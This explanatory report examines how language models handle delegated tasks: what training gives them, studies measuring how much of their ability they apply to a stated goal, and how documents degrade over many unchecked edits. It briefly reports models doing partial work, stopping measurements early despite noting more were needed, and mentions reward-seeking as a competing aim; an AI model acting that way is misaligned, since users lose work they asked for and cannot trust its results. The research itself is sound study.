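# Delegating tasks to language models that lack goal awareness: what prompting and oversight make up for

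## What does it mean to say that a language model lacks goal awareness?

A language model is a computer program that developers train to predict the next piece of a text, and usually train further to follow instructions and complete tasks. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. People first used them mostly for short questions, but now give them whole tasks, such as drafting a report, repairing a program or going through a year of accounts. Delegation means handing over a task with some discretion over how to do it. Delegation between people rests on the unstated assumption that the person doing the work knows, or can find out, what it is for, and will notice if the result does not serve that purpose.

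That assumption is shaky for a language model, because the model has only the text it receives to work from. How shaky it is depends on the training, which has changed a good deal since 2022.

### From predicting text to completing tasks

A language model computes only the probability of each possible next token (a word or a fragment of one) given the text so far, written p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁). *Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024), a philosophical study of these systems, gives the example of entering "Elephants don't play", which ChatGPT completes with "chess". "The violin" would also make a true sentence, but "chess" is more likely because *Elephants Don't Play Chess* is the title of a well-known 1990 robotics paper, and people have repeated the phrase ever since. To produce more than one token, software picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and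 runs the model again.

The first stage of training, pretraining, uses an enormous body of existing text. At each position, the model receives a penalty of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. If that token was "chess" and the model gave it a probability of one half, the penalty is about 0.7; at one tenth, it is about 2.3. The training procedure adjusts the numbers inside the model to reduce the total penalty. The penalty does not depend on whether the text is true or useful. Developers call a model trained this way a base model.

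Base models respond to requests in odd ways. Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, gave an example in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022). When asked to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, GPT-3, the company's 2020 model, might explain gravity, relativity and the Big Bang. That response would be a reasonable continuation of a random web page, but it is useless as an answer.

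OpenAI addressed the problem with a second stage of training, which *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes in three steps. First, about 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the developers trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers, using about 13,000 prompts. Second, the contractors ranked outputs, and the developers used the rankings to train a reward model, a separate network that predicts which output the contractors would prefer. Third, the developers used reinforcement learning to make the language model more likely to produce outputs that the reward model scored highly. The contractors preferred the outputs of the resulting model, InstructGPT, to those of a GPT-3 model of the same size about 85% of the time. They even preferred the outputs of a version with less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters (the adjustable numbers inside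 the network).

OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes InstructGPT's extra training as unlocking abilities that GPT-3 already had, since it took less than 2% of the computing power and data used in pretraining. For delegation, it matters a lot that contractors were told to infer what the writer of each prompt intended, and to skip any prompt whose task was very unclear. InstructGPT therefore learned from strangers' best guesses at what users wanted, and only on requests clear enough for them to guess.

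Developers have since added training on tasks that software can grade. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) defines the method as using a rule-based checker to compare each output with a reference and return a number as the reward. This reward does not use human preferences. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that developers now often use this method to finish training their models.

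The Chinese company DeepSeek documented an unusually pure case in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its developers took a base model, skipped the imitation step, and rewarded only a correct final answer in the required format. The model produced 16 answers to each question, and the training compared each answer's reward rᵢ with the rest of its group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

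Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct and receive a reward of 1, while the others receive 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct answer gets a normalized score of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the text of the correct answers more probable and that of the wrong ones less probable. On AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, the model's score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also grew longer, and it began to recheck its steps and try other approaches, although the reward covered neither habit.

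This is a real but narrow departure from text prediction. The reward depends on the outcome of a whole answer, and plausible wording alone is not rewarded. But the same model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, was weak at writing and at open-domain question answering (questions on any subject), and the developers brought human preferences back into training for its successor, DeepSeek-R1.

The prompt is the text a user or developer gives the model, and the system prompt is the standing part that a developer sets. The context is everything the model can read at a given moment, including the prompt, the conversation, files and tool results. An agent is a language model running in a loop, in which it chooses an action such as a search or a command, reads the result and continues. The harness is the software around the model that supplies its tools, memory, permissions and stopping rules. With the right harness,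 an agent can open a spreadsheet that a bare model could read only if somebody pasted it in.

### Does a text predictor have a goal?

The best-known argument that a language model has no goals of its own comes from the pseudonymous writer janus, in the 2022 essay *Simulators*. The laws of physics govern everything that happens when a student sits an exam, but a bad mark is evidence about the student's knowledge, not about physics. In the same way, janus argues, the trained network is a simulator, a rule for continuing text, and any goals that appear belong to the characters in the text. GPT-3 will work out whom to bribe if the prompt describes a smuggler, and will serve the opposite aim just as readily if the prompt describes a character who has it. A change of scene is enough to remove either character.

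The reasoning is that pretraining scores each prediction immediately, by comparing it with a fixed text. The model's output doesn't affect anything during pretraining, and nobody scores its consequences, so training doesn't push the model to prefer some consequences over others. From this, janus concludes that a predictor can simulate characters who pursue any objective, with any degree of skill up to the model's own. janus calls this the prediction orthogonality thesis.

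The part on skill should matter most to anyone delegating work. A strong model that continues a text as a mediocre analyst would will produce mediocre analysis. Janus adds that no prompt is guaranteed to draw out anything near the model's best.

In the comments on the essay, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, says its core thesis is wrong. He argues that describing the task a network was trained on does not reveal how the network performs it, and says he has seen people confidently draw false conclusions from the essay's picture, such as that these models could never exceed human performance at various tasks. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, defends the essay as a rough guide to what a base model will output, but agrees that it fails for models after training on human feedback. That is a large concession, because hardly anyone delegates work to a base model.

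In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) asks what the same kind of program must learn in order to predict well. People write to achieve something, so a program predicting their next sentence will do better if it can infer from the sentences so far what they believe and want. Andreas claims that language models sometimes infer approximate, partial representations of an author's beliefs, desires and intentions, and that these representations shape the text the models produce.

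Andreas demonstrated the mechanism in a toy experiment. The training data was 10,000 short, generated encyclopedia articles from three types of author, with no bylines. A-authors believed one set of propositions, B-authors believed another, and O-authors believed everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Andreas trained a small network to predict the articles. By the fifth token of an article, a simple statistical readout of the network's internal state identified the type of author with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set that internal state to the average for A-authors, the network produced A-type propositions 89% of the time. The network as a whole did not represent a single consistent set of beliefs, but it could still be steered to write like an author with consistent beliefs.

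The most telling result for real models in Andreas comes from TruthfulQA, a set of questions whose most common answers on the internet are wrong. With a standard prompt, models answered about 38% of the questions truthfully. This rose to 58% when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith" who aimed to be truthful, and fell below 20% when the prompt was full of conspiracy theories. None of the prompts contained information about the test questions. The models' knowledge was the same throughout, but how much of it appeared in their answers depended on the aim that the prompt implied.

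Andreas acknowledges that the experiments show only narrow aspects of belief and intention, and that 42% of the answers were wrong even with the helpful prompt. A more important limit for delegation is that the model infers the aim of the author the text suggests, which may not be the aim of the person who typed the request.

The two accounts are more alike than they seem, since both attribute goals to the author or character behind a text and none to the network as a whole. Neither establishes whether this remains true once developers train a model on tasks. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), drawing on their work at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that it largely does. In their view, pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and later training refines one of them, the Assistant. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) interprets the theory as making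 the Assistant a privileged persona rather than one passing role among many.

Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the line "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual chat formatting. Instead of writing a poem, the model continued the line as a fragment of a programmer's notebook file. So even in a 2026 model, doing what a request asks depended on the text looking like a conversation with an assistant.

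Other evidence fits less well with the idea that a model simply plays whatever character the prompt describes. *PerMix-RLVR* (2026) reports that models trained on automatically graded tasks respond much less to instructions to adopt a persona than models trained on examples do. Grading by outcome may teach a model a way of working that it keeps across characters, though the finding does not prove this. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a summary of the theory, leaves open whether later training also gives a model aims of its own, but notes that the scale of such training increased substantially during 2025.

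"It only predicts text" was a fair description of GPT-3, but it is a poor one of the models people delegate to now. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes a model that can run ambiguous engineering work for days. Any claim about what language models lack therefore has to be specific.

### A working definition

"Goal awareness" is not a standard term. In this report, it means that a model understands what the user wants the work for and uses that understanding to guide and check what it does. A model still lacks goal awareness if it can state the purpose when asked but writes the same report it would have written without knowing the purpose.

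The definition concerns behaviour and makes no claim about consciousness. A simple test is to give the model the same files and task with a different purpose and see whether the work changes to suit. A related notion, goal-directedness, is how far a model uses its abilities towards a goal it has been given. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) similarly recommends studying this by observing how behaviour unfolds in realistic simulations instead of trying to detect goals inside the system.

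Goal awareness also doesn't require a model to have goals of its own. Barandiaran and Almendros deny that language models generate their own norms or goals, but accept that they can engage in tasks structured by a purpose. In delegation, the purpose comes from the user, and what matters is how much it shapes the model's work.

### Four gaps

Suppose the finance officer of a small charity gives a model a workbook and writes, "Summarise this budget for Thursday's meeting." At that meeting, the trustees have to decide whether they can afford to fill a vacant post. The request can fail in four separate ways, and preventing one does not prevent the others.

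The first is unstated purpose. Nothing in the request or the workbook mentions the vacancy, so the model writes a balanced summary with the largest items on top and gives staff costs a single line. It may be an excellent budget summary, but a colleague would have known that the vacancy mattered from conversations that were not in the model's context. This problem is called underspecification, which means that the request leaves open something its success depends on. The usual remedy is a better prompt that states the audience and the decision at stake, and the TruthfulQA result gives some reason to expect that stating an aim changes the work.

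Suppose the officer does that. The model now writes about the vacancy, but it works from the front sheet and ignores a later one on pension contributions, even though it can combine the two. Marks and colleagues describe the same kind of incomplete effort in programming, where a base model that can write high-quality code often produces something worse, because high-quality code is not always the most probable continuation. Developers try to close this gap through training, and users by asking for the work in steps or paying for more computation before the answer. How much of the gap remains in current models has to be measured.

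The draft then says that the charity can afford the post, but this result is unchecked, and the figure is wrong because it leaves out the pension contributions. Models have improved at the mechanical parts of checking. The model in *DeepSeek-R1* learned to go back over its own steps, *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* reports that training a model solely to judge its own answers also improves the answers, and Anthropic credits Fable 5.2 with flagging results that do not reproduce. But the first two of those gains come from tasks with an answer key. There is no answer key for whether seven trustees can reach a decision from a one-page summary, and they may be unable to even if all its arithmetic is correct.

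The remedy is verification, which means checking the result against evidence other than the model's own report. The officer can recompute the total from the workbook, or give the draft and its purpose to a judge model, a language model that assesses another model's output. Oversight is the broader term for a person or other software watching, approving, correcting or stopping the work. It can catch failures from any of the four gaps if someone can give it enough attention.

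The last problem is a lack of persistence. The trustees like the corrected page, ask for one every month, and mention that restricted grants should not count as income. A month later the officer pastes the new workbook into a new conversation, and the model counts the grants as income. In 2022 janus observed that GPT models typically had no continuity of state between calls, and Andreas listed a mechanism for forming long-term memories among the parts they lacked. The common remedy is for the harness to save notes and load them into the next session, or to store a persistent objective, a goal that keeps an agent working across turns until it meets a condition or reaches a limit. The model still works from its context, so the rule about grants carries over only if a person or a program saves it and adds it to the new context.

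## How much of its ability does a model apply to the goal it is given?

When a model returns poor work, the user usually cannot tell whether it could not have done better or did not use all of its ability. A model that lacks the ability needs a smaller task or has to be replaced with a stronger one, while a model that uses only part of its ability may do better with a different prompt or different training. An ordinary benchmark score doesn't show which is the case, because 60% could be the best a weak model can do or far below what a strong model can do.

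In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) proposed a way to separate a model's ability from how much of that ability it uses. They tested a model's abilities one at a time, calculated how well a model with those abilities would do on a larger task if it used them fully, and compared that with how well the model actually did.

### A score that allows for ability

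The comparison gives a number for goal-directedness, GD:

GD = (actual return − random return) / (return with full use of ability − random return)

The return is the model's average score on the task, for example the height of a tower it has to build. The random return is the average score of a player that acts at random.

Here is an invented example. Stacking two blocks at random gives a tower of 15.0 cm on average, a model using its full ability would average 17.0 cm, and the model in fact averages 16.2 cm. Then

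GD = (16.2 − 15.0) / (17.0 − 15.0) = 1.2 / 2.0 = 0.6

so the model achieved 60% of the improvement over chance that its abilities allowed. Now take a second model that is worse at measuring blocks, and whose full ability would give only 16.2 cm. If it also averages 16.2 cm, its score is 1. The towers are equally tall, but only the first model left something unused.

A score of 0 means the model did no better than chance, and a negative score means it did worse. A score above 1 means the researchers underestimated its ability. The measure's main weakness is that it relies on this estimate, since nobody can observe full ability directly. If the correct estimate for the first model were 16.6 cm instead of 17.0 cm, its score would be 0.75.

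### The block-stacking tasks

Everitt and colleagues ran their tests in a text-only world of three, four or five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm tall. The model writes a command, such as to measure or stack a block, and reads the result before writing the next. Each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. The instructions explain this error and state that repeated measurements give a better idea of the true height. They set no limit on the number of measurements.

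Repeated measurements make a model's rankings much more accurate. If two blocks are 8.0 and 8.5 cm tall, a model that measures each once will rank them wrongly about one time in three. Averaging nine measurements of each reduces the error rate to about one in ten.

In the simplest task, Information Gathering, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. This requires estimating block heights, so the researchers also tested each model on height estimation alone and recorded its errors. They then simulated 10,000 attempts by a player with exactly this ability. Each simulation took the true heights of a set of blocks, added to each an error drawn from the model's own record, chose the two blocks that now looked tallest, and recorded their true combined height. The average of these combined heights is the return expected if the model fully uses its ability.

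The other three tasks have more parts. In Cognitive Effort, the model knows the heights of the blocks and has to divide them into two towers so that the shorter one is as tall as possible. The researchers separately tested how many arrangements it could list, how accurately it could work out their heights, and whether it could pick the best one. In Plan and Execute, the model also has to build the towers, with a 20% chance that a random action replaces its own and a 20% chance that an irrelevant Wikipedia passage appears. In the Combined task, the model also doesn't know the heights, so it has to measure the blocks first.

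The researchers tested eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with 30 runs for each task and number of blocks. Newer models have since replaced all eight, so the scores are out of date, but the method is still usable. The researchers also tried models that reason at length before answering, but these often invented the environment's replies, which made systematic testing difficult.

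### Models measured less when measuring was only a step

All eight models took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run of the Combined task, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take multiple measurements, then wrote "for now, I'll proceed" and built a suboptimal tower. The charity summary that left out the pension sheet failed in the same way.

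No model clearly reached a score of 1, meaning full goal-directedness, on Information Gathering or the Combined task, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close enough that a score of 1 can't be ruled out statistically. Several models scored 1 on Cognitive Effort, though there was nothing to measure on that task.

The scores also differed from what performance alone would suggest. No model did Plan and Execute perfectly, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored very high on it because they built towers as well within the larger task as they did in isolation. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o built towers nearly perfectly in isolation but did no better than the others on the larger task, so their scores were lower.

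The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. The order also mostly held in a further test, in which a tower of 15 blocks collapsed partway and the model could rebuild it or give up, though the Gemini models did not fit the pattern. Everitt and colleagues take this as a sign that goal-directedness is partly a property of the model and not of the task. That is plausible, but all the tests took place in the same toy world, and the researchers say that establishing it would ideally take hundreds of tasks in tens of domains.

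Language models often do worse as their context gets longer, which might have explained the whole result. To check, the researchers led the Gemini models through the subtasks one by one in a single conversation, so that the context was at least as long as in the full task. The models generally did better this way than when they handled the full task alone, so length was not the full explanation, at least for the Gemini models, the only ones tested this way. But the models also no longer had to decide when to stop measuring and start building, so the check can't distinguish a lack of effort from poor judgement about when to move on.

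### Does encouragement help?

Everitt and colleagues tested whether encouragement improves performance, using one model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, on one task, Information Gathering. Adding "really go for it" to the system prompt improved performance, while adding a statement that the answer didn't matter in other runs reduced it, especially with five blocks. Even with encouragement, the model performed far below what its measuring ability should have allowed.

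*Motivation in Large Language Models* (Nahum, Sklar and colleagues, 2026) found a similar asymmetry in a broader experiment. It put ten motivational prefixes in front of tasks from a set of about 1,300, using five models that included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. One prefix promised a $1,000 reward, and another described the task as probably too difficult and effort as pointless. The discouraging prefixes reliably made the work worse and shorter. The encouraging ones had mixed effects that depended on the model and the wording, and where they helped, they raised apparent effort more than quality. Threatening a loss of money worked better than promising a gain on every model except Llama 3.

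Some of the evidence on effort comes from a judge model's ratings and some from response length, though a long response is not necessarily a careful one. Still, it is fairly clear that a prompt suggesting the work is unimportant can reduce a model's effort, and that enthusiasm in the prompt does not reliably restore it.

Many current models also have a setting for how much reasoning to do. *An Experimental Design Approach to Evaluating Agentic AI's Autonomous Model Discovery* (2026) tested the effect of this setting on two coding agents. A higher setting clearly increased the number of tokens the agents used, and the median script grew from 127 lines for one agent and 165 for the other to about 260 for both. Performance improved on only some of the metrics. Effort takes computation, but using more computation does not ensure that the extra work goes where the task needs it.

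### What the score assumes

The gap can be called a lack of goal-directedness only if the model knows how the parts of a task fit together. Everitt and colleagues report, based on the logs, that models nearly always did. On the three tasks that involved arranging blocks, however, all the models needed a nudge before they reliably recognised that their first arrangement might not be the best, so the scores on those tasks are for models that had some help.

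A more serious problem is that a model that can do each part of a task may still fail to do them together. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) measured how often models fail a combined problem when they can solve every step of it. In the Llama 3 family, the failure rate was 72% for the smallest model and 39% for the largest, with no improvement between the 70-billion and 405-billion-parameter versions. These failures did not always disappear in models trained to reason.

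*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why a model may do the parts of a long task well but still fail at the whole. Partway through the task, the model faces situations that never arise when it practises the parts separately, and a low error rate on the parts does not limit its errors in those situations. If this happened with the blocks, the estimate of the models' full ability was too high, which makes them look less goal-directed than they were.

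Other results are harder to explain by ability alone. *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition* (2026) took only tasks that a model had solved three times out of three in isolation and put several into one prompt. Accuracy fell on every dataset except two whose tasks need little reasoning. In most datasets, fewer than 1% of responses reached the context limit, so running out of context was not the cause. On competition mathematics, the models sometimes returned fewer answers than there were problems. The paper's subtitle calls this "implicit budgeting", and the pattern fits the idea that models spread a limited amount of reasoning across everything in the prompt.

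*Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models* (2025) similarly found that models left out parts of a request by default, although they could produce longer and fuller answers when given a more detailed prompt. In a simple decision task in *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025), 89% of a model's written rationales were correct, but the model often failed to act on them. Gemini 1.5 Pro's remark about taking more measurements is a small example of this. Both explanations are probably partly true, and the block tasks cannot show how much each contributes.

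The estimate can also be too low. The method assumes that a model comes closer to full effort on a short subtask than on a long task. But in one published run of the height-estimation subtask, Gemini 1.5 Flash averaged three measurements and stopped, although it could have taken as many as it liked. The method treats errors from runs like this as the limit of the model's ability. A model that stops early on both the subtask and the full task could therefore score 1, so a low score is stronger evidence of a shortfall than a high score is of full effort.

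Finally, GD measures progress only towards the goal in the prompt. Developers may also have trained a model to keep its answers short and finish promptly, and that can conflict with measuring a block ten times. *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?* (2026) describes a conflict of this kind, in which agents optimised to finish with as few interactions as possible fail to learn enough about their surroundings. Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, likewise found narrow and repetitive behaviour in agents after standard reinforcement learning on tasks. (Reward-seeking, or acting to please whatever grades the model, is a more worrying kind of competing aim.)

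This gives some force to the objection in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Behaviour alone may not distinguish the goal of winning a tennis match from the goal of winning it within a certain time. Similarly, a model that measures each block once might be fully directed at building a decent tower quickly. The objection is a good reason not to read GD as a fact about a model's "real" goal. It matters less for delegation, because the user has set the goal and the model falls short of it either way.

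### Do newer models still fall short?

The closest tests of newer models pose the same practical problem of how much information to gather before settling on an answer, though they do not calculate GD. In *Failing to Explore*, JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) gave models a fixed number of queries to find, for example, the highest point of a hidden curve with many moderate peaks and one tall, narrow one. Models often found a moderate peak and spent the rest of their queries around it. GPT-5 scored 62% to 93% as high as scripts a few lines long, depending on the task and the number of queries.

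Models scored higher when the same total number of queries was split among several independent attempts and the best result was kept. On these tasks, splitting provably cannot beat the best possible single attempt, so the models could have got more out of their queries without any change in their underlying abilities.

Agents show a similar weakness when searching in a more realistic setting. *You Know What I Mean* (2026) tested whether agents could find the item that somebody refers to in a conversation. In 70–92% of the stronger models' failures, the agent never came across the right item. When these models did come across it, they selected it 87–91% of the time. Several agents made little progress after their first few tool calls.

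An October 2026 experiment with noisy measurements shows that models don't simply need to check more. In *Explore or Confirm?*, Karim and Keon (2026) simulated a laboratory that could make 60 measurements to find a good candidate among 160,000. Each measurement could test a new candidate or take a second reading of a promising one. The models had no tools, and no memory beyond a record of past orders and readings. The table shows the results on an artificial landscape where the best possible candidate is worth 8.76.

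| Model or script | Measurements spent on re-testing | True value of final choice |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 7.70 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 91% | 7.76 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75% | 7.62 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44% | 7.67 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 7.69 |
| Script guided by a simple model of its readings | 38% | 7.93 |
| Script that guesses near its current best | 24% | 7.87 |

All five models chose worse candidates than either script, but for different reasons. Gemini 3.1 Pro explored about as well as the guessing script, then often chose a candidate it had measured only once. The three models at the top of the table re-tested candidates far too much. Giving them a summary of their past readings barely changed how much they re-tested, but giving them a list of untried candidates reduced it. This suggests that they re-tested because they had run out of ideas for new candidates.

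This complicates the earlier finding about block heights. The number of measurements is a reasonable sign of effort when a model can measure without limit or penalty, as in Everitt and colleagues' study. When measurements are scarce, a high count may result from a missing ability. Results also vary by task. On one set of real protein data, GPT-6.1 Sol re-tested only 19% of the time and chose slightly better candidates than any of the scripts, though Karim and Keon consider its lead over the guessing script uncertain.

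### Looking inside the model

A model can make a wrong move while pursuing the right goal if it has misread the situation, so its behaviour alone is ambiguous. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to resolve this ambiguity in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* by combining behavioural tests with readings of a model's activations, the numbers inside the network as it processes text.

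In one study, GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small open model from OpenAI, moved through mazes towards a goal square one step at a time. The mazes were text grids between 7 and 15 squares wide, and the model could see the whole grid. Its moves became less accurate as the grids grew larger and the walls denser, but rotating or mirroring a grid made no significant difference. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time.

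A useless key was more of a problem. When there was no door to open, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned from text about games that keys mean progress, and that the goal in the prompt did not always override this association.

The researchers trained probes, which are small separate networks, to reconstruct information from the model's activations. One probe labelled about 70% of the squares correctly. It often missed walls, but its estimates of where the agent and the goal were averaged less than two squares off, even on the largest grids. Another probe, applied to the activations after the model had reasoned, predicted the model's next move correctly 66% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. It got the first five moves right in only a few percent of cases,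 so there was some evidence that the model planned, but little that it planned far ahead.

The researchers then compared the model's moves with the maps decoded from its activations. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right on the decoded map. Those errors seem to come from a faulty picture of the maze rather than a failure to pursue the goal. They would still have lowered a goal-directedness score based only on behaviour, unless map-reading had been measured separately.

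That 58% should be treated with some caution. In an open grid, two of the four possible moves often lead towards the goal, so some matches will occur by chance. The real maze also predicted the model's moves slightly better overall than the decoded map did. And a probe can extract information that the model doesn't use. When the researchers replaced activations with those from a maze where the agent or goal was elsewhere, the model's moves changed only if the activations were replaced in all layers at once and at particular points in the text. Replacing them in single layers at the points the researchers had probed had no effect.

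In November 2026, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues published stronger causal evidence in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*. They gave a 32-billion-parameter coding model lists of two to four steps to program, such as checking whether any words in a list are palindromes. They found 122 attention heads (parts of the network that bring information from earlier text to the current position) whose output encoded the next step. Three tokens before the code for that step began, they could use this output to describe the step correctly over 90% of the time. When they transplanted the encoding from a Python program into a C++ one, the model usually wrote code for the same step in C++.

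The model does not seem to carry this encoding along as it writes. Passing information from one token to the next uses up a layer of the network, and only 24 of the 64 layers remain when the encoding becomes readable. It could therefore be passed along for at most 24 tokens, yet it persists for well over 30. Sen Sharma and colleagues propose that the model repeatedly rereads the instructions, compares them with the work so far and picks out what remains. When they changed what a broader set of 250 heads read from the instructions partway through the output, the model switched to the substituted step about 94% of the time. Their evidence for how the model tracks its progress is weaker, since a similar intervention on the tracking worked only 57% of the time.

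The goals in this experiment were explicit programming steps, and knowing those is much simpler than knowing what a piece of work is for. But if larger models work in the same way, the wording of the task keeps influencing the work long after the model first reads it, and the model cannot reread a purpose missing from the context. Models of this size also did not reliably keep to an encoded goal when the researchers put unexpected obstacles in the way.

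## How reliable is delegated work when nobody checks it along the way?

A model edits the charity's monthly budget page many times. If it gets a figure wrong in March and nobody notices, the April version starts from the wrong figure, and so does every version after it. A single task, such as building a tower of blocks, doesn't measure how much damage accumulates this way.

In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) had 19 models make long series of edits to real documents, and nobody corrected anything between edits. After 20 edits, the three strongest models had lost about a quarter of the documents' content on average, and the average loss across all 19 was about half.

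### Editing a document, then undoing the edit

The DELEGATE-52 test pairs every edit with its inverse, so researchers can grade 20 edits in a row without needing a correct answer for each one. One of the documents is the accounting ledger of the non-profit Hack Club. The model first splits the ledger into separate files by type of expense. Then, in a new session with no record of the first, it merges the files back into one in date order. If the model makes no mistakes, the result matches the original ledger, so software can compare the two. Ten of these round trips in a row make 20 interactions.

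The documents come from 52 fields, including accounting, crystallography, subtitling and music notation. Each is 2,000 to 5,000 tokens long, and the model also receives 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of related files that it doesn't need.

For each field, the researchers wrote a program that extracts the content of a document and scores how much of it has survived, on a scale that tops out at 100. In a recipe, the ingredients count for 40% of the score, the steps for 40% and the tips for 20%. Writing 200 g of butter as 0.2 kg costs nothing, but changing it to 800 g costs a lot. A score of 75 therefore does not mean that a quarter of the words are wrong. (The researchers also tried GPT-5.4 as a judge model, but its ratings agreed only moderately with the programs' scores.)

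The instructions specify each edit exactly, so an unstated purpose can't explain the losses. Refusals don't explain them either, because the models attempted all or part of the edit in 94% of a sample of about 12,000 steps. In 17% of steps they attempted only part of it, which is the incomplete effort described in the previous section. Partial edits probably make the scores too high, because a smaller change is easier to undo.

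The method has some limitations. It's impossible to tell from a low score whether the model went wrong while making the edit or undoing it, and people rarely ask for half their edits to be reversed. The test also has to leave out open-ended requests, such as improving the style of a text, because no instruction can reverse those exactly.

Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with an average score of 96.8 after the first round trip and 80.9 after the tenth. Laban and colleagues count a model as ready for delegated work in a field if it still scores at least 98 after 20 interactions. Gemini 3.1 Pro met this standard in 11 of the 52 fields. Python was the only field in which most models met it (17 of 19). Models did better on code and on repetitive, highly structured documents than on prose, which fits with developers having trained them heavily on tasks that software can grade.

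### A few large errors did most of the damage

Average scores fall smoothly, but individual documents mostly lose points in large drops. Laban and colleagues define a critical error as a loss of at least 10 points in one round trip. These errors accounted for 81% to 97% of all points lost, depending on the model (86% for Gemini 3.1 Pro). By the end, 38% of Gemini's documents had at least one critical error, compared with about half of Claude Opus 4.6's and 55% of GPT-5.4's. The stronger models made small errors about as often as the others, but scored higher because their critical errors came later and in fewer rounds.

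This makes spot checks less reassuring than they seem. The finance officer might compare the first two versions of the budget page with the workbook, find them perfect and stop checking. But those two versions would most likely be perfect even if the model went on to damage the page badly.

The kind of damage also depends on the model. Missing content accounted for at least 70% of the loss in the two weakest models, GPT-4o and GPT-5 Nano, but only 22–27% in the two Claude 4.6 models, where the rest was content that was still there but wrong. A reader may notice that a ledger has shrunk by half, but would have to check a ledger of the right length against the original to find wrong amounts.

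### Why a short test is a poor guide to long work

It would be convenient if one round trip were enough to predict ten. The simplest rule assumes that every round trip preserves the same fraction r of what is left, so that

score after n round trips = 100 × rⁿ

Gemini 3.1 Pro preserved 96.8% in the first round trip, so r is 0.968. The rule gives a final score of 72, because 0.968 to the tenth power is 0.72. That is nearly nine points below the actual score. The table shows the same comparison for seven of the models.

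| Model | Score after 2 interactions | Score after 20 by the rule | Actual score after 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 72 | 80.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 56 | 71.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 55 | 73.1 |
| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 41 | 48.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 39 | 64.1 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 82.4 | 14 | 35.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 76.0 | 6 | 35.8 |

The rule is too pessimistic for all 19 models, and by very different amounts. One reason is that it applies the average loss to every document. Suppose a model leaves three quarters of its documents untouched, and each of the others loses 12.8% of its remaining content in every round trip. The average after one round trip is 96.8, the same as Gemini's. After ten, the damaged documents have kept about a quarter of their content and the other documents are still intact, so the average is about 81. This example is invented, and real losses are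 less regular, but it is consistent with Gemini being ready for some fields and poor in others.

Another reason is that most of the longer runs had to repeat some edits, because each document came with only five to ten different ones, and repeated edits do less harm. In a side experiment, GPT-5.4 ended at 87.1 when it made and undid the same edit ten times, but at 66.9 when it cycled through different ones. In the main test, the first five round trips never repeated an edit. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 13.4 points over those five, which left it at 86.6, close to the 85 the rule gives. It lost only 5.7 points in the second half of the run. Laban and colleagues suspect that ten different edits would have done more damage, and real work seldom consists of the same few requests in rotation. Repetition can't be the only reason, though, because for Kimi K2.5 the rule was already about 11 points too low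 after five round trips.

A short test separates strong models from weak ones but is much worse at separating models that start close together. The five best models after two interactions were also the five best after 20. But GPT-5 began slightly ahead of Kimi K2.5 and finished almost 16 points behind. In the first round trip, GPT-5 made critical errors in 15% of documents, against 19% for Kimi K2.5, but by the end the figures were 72% and 61%. When most of the damage comes from rare events, one round trip contains too few to show how often they will happen later.

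The researchers also extended the test to 100 interactions for four OpenAI models. Losses continued after the twentieth interaction, though more slowly, and GPT-5.4 ended below 60.

### Tools, longer documents and irrelevant files

Laban and colleagues also tested four OpenAI models as agents that could search, replace text and run code in a basic harness. All four did worse than in the main test, where models had to write out each edited document in full. Their final scores were about six points lower on average, though GPT-5.4 lost only three, going from 71.5 to 68.3. They did worse even though an agent with these tools should be able to leave most of a file alone, while a model that writes out the whole document has many chances to miscopy something.

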